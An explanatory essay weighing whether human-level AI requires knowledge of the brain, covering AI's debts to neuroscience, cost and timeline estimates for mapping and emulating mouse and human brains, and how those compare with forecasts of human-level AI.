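Early engineers learned from birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, measured the lift of curved, bird-like wings and published a book on bird flight in 1889. The Wright brothers noticed that birds balance by twisting their wing tips and built a similar twist into their gliders.

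Other advances came from departing from how birds fly. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, but in 1799 George Cayley sketched a machine with a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust. The Wrights tested about 200 small model wings in their own wind tunnel in 1901. They also needed a light petrol engine, which inventors could not have had a few decades earlier. So flight took a good design, a lot of trial and error, and enough power, much as Moravec thought AI would.

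Orville Wright later compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, since watching rarely reveals the method to someone who doesn't already know it. Neuroscientists may have the same difficulty, since Lappalainen's team already knew what their circuit was for.

The comparison with flight is limited because intelligence has no measure as simple as whether a machine has left the ground, or as lift, which the Wrights could measure in a wind tunnel without a bird. Aeroplanes also still lack some of birds' abilities, such as landing on a twig or getting energy from seeds, while human-level AI has to do nearly all the mental work that people do. Flight shows that engineers can match nature's main result without copying its method, but some human ability might still be out of reach until someone learns how the brain does it.

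### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The artificial neuron and the design of image-recognition networks were both inspired by the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small patch of the scene, and others that respond to an edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1980 network. LeCun and others later trained similar networks, and AlexNet descended from those.

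Reinforcement learning came more from psychology. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on experiments about how animals learn to expect rewards. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that some dopamine neurons behave much like the error signal in the resulting algorithm, so AI helped explain the brain.

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), which grew out of a workshop in August 2025, gives a longer list of ideas that AI took from neuroscience. It includes the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, because the surroundings of an image also change how cells in the visual cortex respond to it. This example is doubtful, since the mechanism came from work on machine translation, and a resemblance noticed afterwards doesn't show that it came from neuroscience.

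Fellous and colleagues also describe large differences between language models and brains. The models break their input into tokens, do huge numbers of multiplications at every step and have little of the feedback found in brains. Their weights change only during training, whereas animals learn over seconds, hours and years.

The ideas AI has borrowed from the brain are mostly old, and none of them needed a map of its wiring. AI's largest recent gains came from the transformer, better data, bigger training runs and reinforcement learning on language models, and had little to do with new discoveries about the brain. The MICrONS project mapped the wiring in part of a mouse's brain. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, it began in the mid-2010s, when a US intelligence research agency asked whether AI could improve by learning how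 the brain learns. By the time the main results came out in 2025, AI had changed enormously without them.

### What the brain may still offer

Neuroscience seems most likely to help close the gap in continual learning. Fellous and colleagues suggest giving networks some connections that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new lessons don't erase old ones. Signals modelled on dopamine and similar chemicals could mark when something is worth learning. They also propose a fast memory like that of the hippocampus, and compact rules, loosely like a genome, that would grow a network with useful structure before training starts. They would put memory and computation in the same place to save energy.

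They go further and hypothesise that a system must sense and act on the world to be generally intelligent, because every generally intelligent agent we know of has a body. This evidence is weak, since the same reasoning in 1900 would have implied that anything that flies has to flap its wings.

Another proposal concerns the rewards used to train AI systems. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. These circuits lie deep in the brain, outside the samples of cortex mapped so far, and help make animals bond, play and care for their young. Marblestone and Payne think developers could learn from them how to design rewards that make AI more cooperative. They want to map the circuits in male and female mice, prairie voles, tree shrews and naked mole-rats, whose social lives are very different, to see which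 circuits differ. Such a map might make AI safer without bringing human-level AI any closer.

All of these are hopes so far. Fellous and colleagues admit that their field has too few visible success stories, that most AI researchers "do not care about neuroscience", and that companies prefer to invest in the methods they already have. That choice is understandable while those methods keep improving, but it could leave useful ideas from the brain untested for years.

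### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse with electron microscopes. Its report, *Scaling up connectomics*, recommends aiming for a complete map in the next 10 to 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. Schons reports that the plan called for 20 microscopes running for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and that the whole project could take 17 years.

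Correcting the traced neurons would cost far more, at $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome estimated that the work would take about 100,000 person-years, or nearly three hours per neuron. A pyramidal neuron can take 40 hours, so the cost estimate may have been too low for the methods of the time.

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds $800 million for lining up the images and tracing the cells by computer, bringing the total to between $8 billion and $22 billion. Correction makes up 86% to 95% of that total. Payne, who runs the barcode developer E11 Bio, predicted in December 2024 that a mouse map would be possible within five years at a hundredth of the cost.

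That prediction is ambitious, but the arithmetic behind it is reasonable. The 84-fold speed-up from Google's PATHFINDER would reduce the cost of correction to between $83 million and $250 million. Payne expects expansion microscopy to make imaging 10 times cheaper and better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. If these improvements worked together, a mouse map would cost roughly $110 million to $360 million. But they may not combine, because Google tested PATHFINDER on electron-microscope images and the cheaper imaging uses light microscopes.

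Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, near the bottom of that range. Marblestone and Payne expect the price to fall to about $30 million in the near future. They ask the US government for $150 million to map five animals in five years, finishing the first mouse by the end of the second year. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Payne's organisation would supply much of the technology and Marblestone co-founded the group that set it up.

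Public plans are more cautious. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 with eleven grants. NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute, says several of them are for mapping the mouse brain. Schons reports that the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Correction is also still unsolved. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call it the slowest step. They trained a single network on 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, fish and fly tissue, and it reached human-level accuracy across species. This makes the cheaper estimates more plausible. But a network as accurate as a person on each decision will still make many mistakes over 70 million neurons, and someone has to find the ones that matter.

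### From small animals to people

A map is only part of an emulation, so the dates for emulations are later. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals and think success there would help justify the much larger sums needed for mammals. They also note that the field has no standard test for whether an emulation is good enough.

A dataset that combines a small animal's wiring and activity is nearly complete. Schons describes a project by Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus that recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

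The table gives the main forecasts, with dates worked out from when each was made.

| Goal | When | Cost | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of a mouse brain | 2033 to 2038 | $8 billion to $22 billion with 2023 methods | Wellcome |
| Map of a mouse brain | After about five years of work | $100 million | Schons |
| Emulation of a fly or small fish | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | Schons |
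| Emulation of a mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Schons |
| Emulation of a human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Schons |
| Human brain map running on brain-like chips | 2045 or later | Not given | Fellous and colleagues |

Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says the mouse and human ones depend on success with a small animal. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and emulation could take ten years longer for a mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for a human. That would put a human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. The emulation would be of a generic human brain, built from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

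The human map is the most expensive part. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, and estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. But microscopes have to scan the brain's whole volume, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At that ratio, if a mouse map costs $100 million, a human map would cost $240 billion. An emulation would therefore cost tens of billions only if mapping becomes several times cheaper again by the 2040s.

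Recording is even further behind. In the 1980s, Schons writes, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. If recording kept improving at its average rate over the past 40 years, it would reach the mouse level around 2050 and the human level around 2080. Schons's dates for mice and people therefore assume that researchers will learn to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

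### Forecasts of human-level AI

Most forecasts of human-level AI, even from people who disagree, are earlier than these dates for a human emulation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

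The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

These forecasts are for somewhat different milestones, since AI could match experts in every field well before it automated all work. They also rest on judgment, and Patel's changed by years within a few months. But even Erdil's median comes before the late 2040s. Patel and Erdil disagree about how quickly present methods will improve and spread, which a wiring map of the human brain would not settle.

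What the brain dates imply for AI depends on whether brain knowledge is necessary. If it is, human-level AI can't arrive before the knowledge does, and will probably arrive some time after, because engineers still have to turn the knowledge into a working system. The brain dates are then a lower bound on the wait. If the brain is only one route among several, AI will arrive by whichever is fastest:

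date of human-level AI = the earlier of (date by the brain route, date by any other route)

In that case, the dates from brain research give a rough upper bound on when human-level AI will arrive, but no lower bound. They give an upper bound because a working emulation of a generic human brain could do nearly all the mental work people do, and so would count as human-level AI. This bound isn't very useful, though, because the estimates are so uncertain and nobody has promised to fund the work.

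Someone who accepts 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, and is sure that a human emulation can't come before the late 2040s, must give at most a 50% probability to the idea that AI needs a human emulation first to be consistent. If the probability were higher, human-level AI would have less than an even chance of arriving by 2040. Under Patel's forecast, the maximum is much lower.

The lower bound also depends on what kind of knowledge AI would need. If it needs a complete emulation of a human brain, the bound is the late 2040s. If it needs the wiring of a mouse's reward or memory circuits, the bound might be the early 2030s, plus the time it takes to work out what the wiring does. If it needs only a general principle, brain-mapping timelines don't give a lower bound. Hubel and Wiesel changed computer vision by recording from one cell at a time, and somebody could publish a comparable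 finding about memory next year.

The strictest version of the claim looks unlikely, because AI has reached or passed expert level in much of mathematics and programming without a map of any mammal's brain, and its scores on ordinary paid work are rising quickly. The case for needing some knowledge of the brain is stronger for continual learning, where progress has been slower and animals clearly do something that language models don't. But a good engineering solution would work just as well there.

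### Whether AI could speed up neuroscience

AI has already brought forward the projected dates in brain research by automating correction, and it could bring them forward further. It can also write analysis software and fit models to data. Fellous and colleagues hope that future language models will find patterns in neural recordings that people miss.

But speeding up one step helps only until another becomes the slowest. Even if software could correct Wellcome's mouse map instantly and for free, the project would still need five years of imaging, and Payne allows up to two more for processing the images. More microscopes would shorten the imaging. Wellcome's plan of running 20 microscopes for five years amounts to 100 microscope-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years, so imaging it in five years would require 48,000 microscopes.

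Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing. Tissue preparation can't go faster than its chemical reactions, many steps have to happen in order, and much of the skill takes years to learn at the bench. Checking an emulation has a similar limit, because researchers have to watch a real mouse for a month to find out whether a model mouse learns the same way over that time.

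If human-level AI requires knowledge of the brain, only AI below human level can help researchers acquire it. Present systems may still help a great deal, because their skills in mathematics and programming are useful for analyzing large datasets. They are weaker at judging which findings matter, which is a large part of deciding what to measure next. An AI that could also do this well would already be close to human level, without the brain knowledge that was assumed to be necessary.
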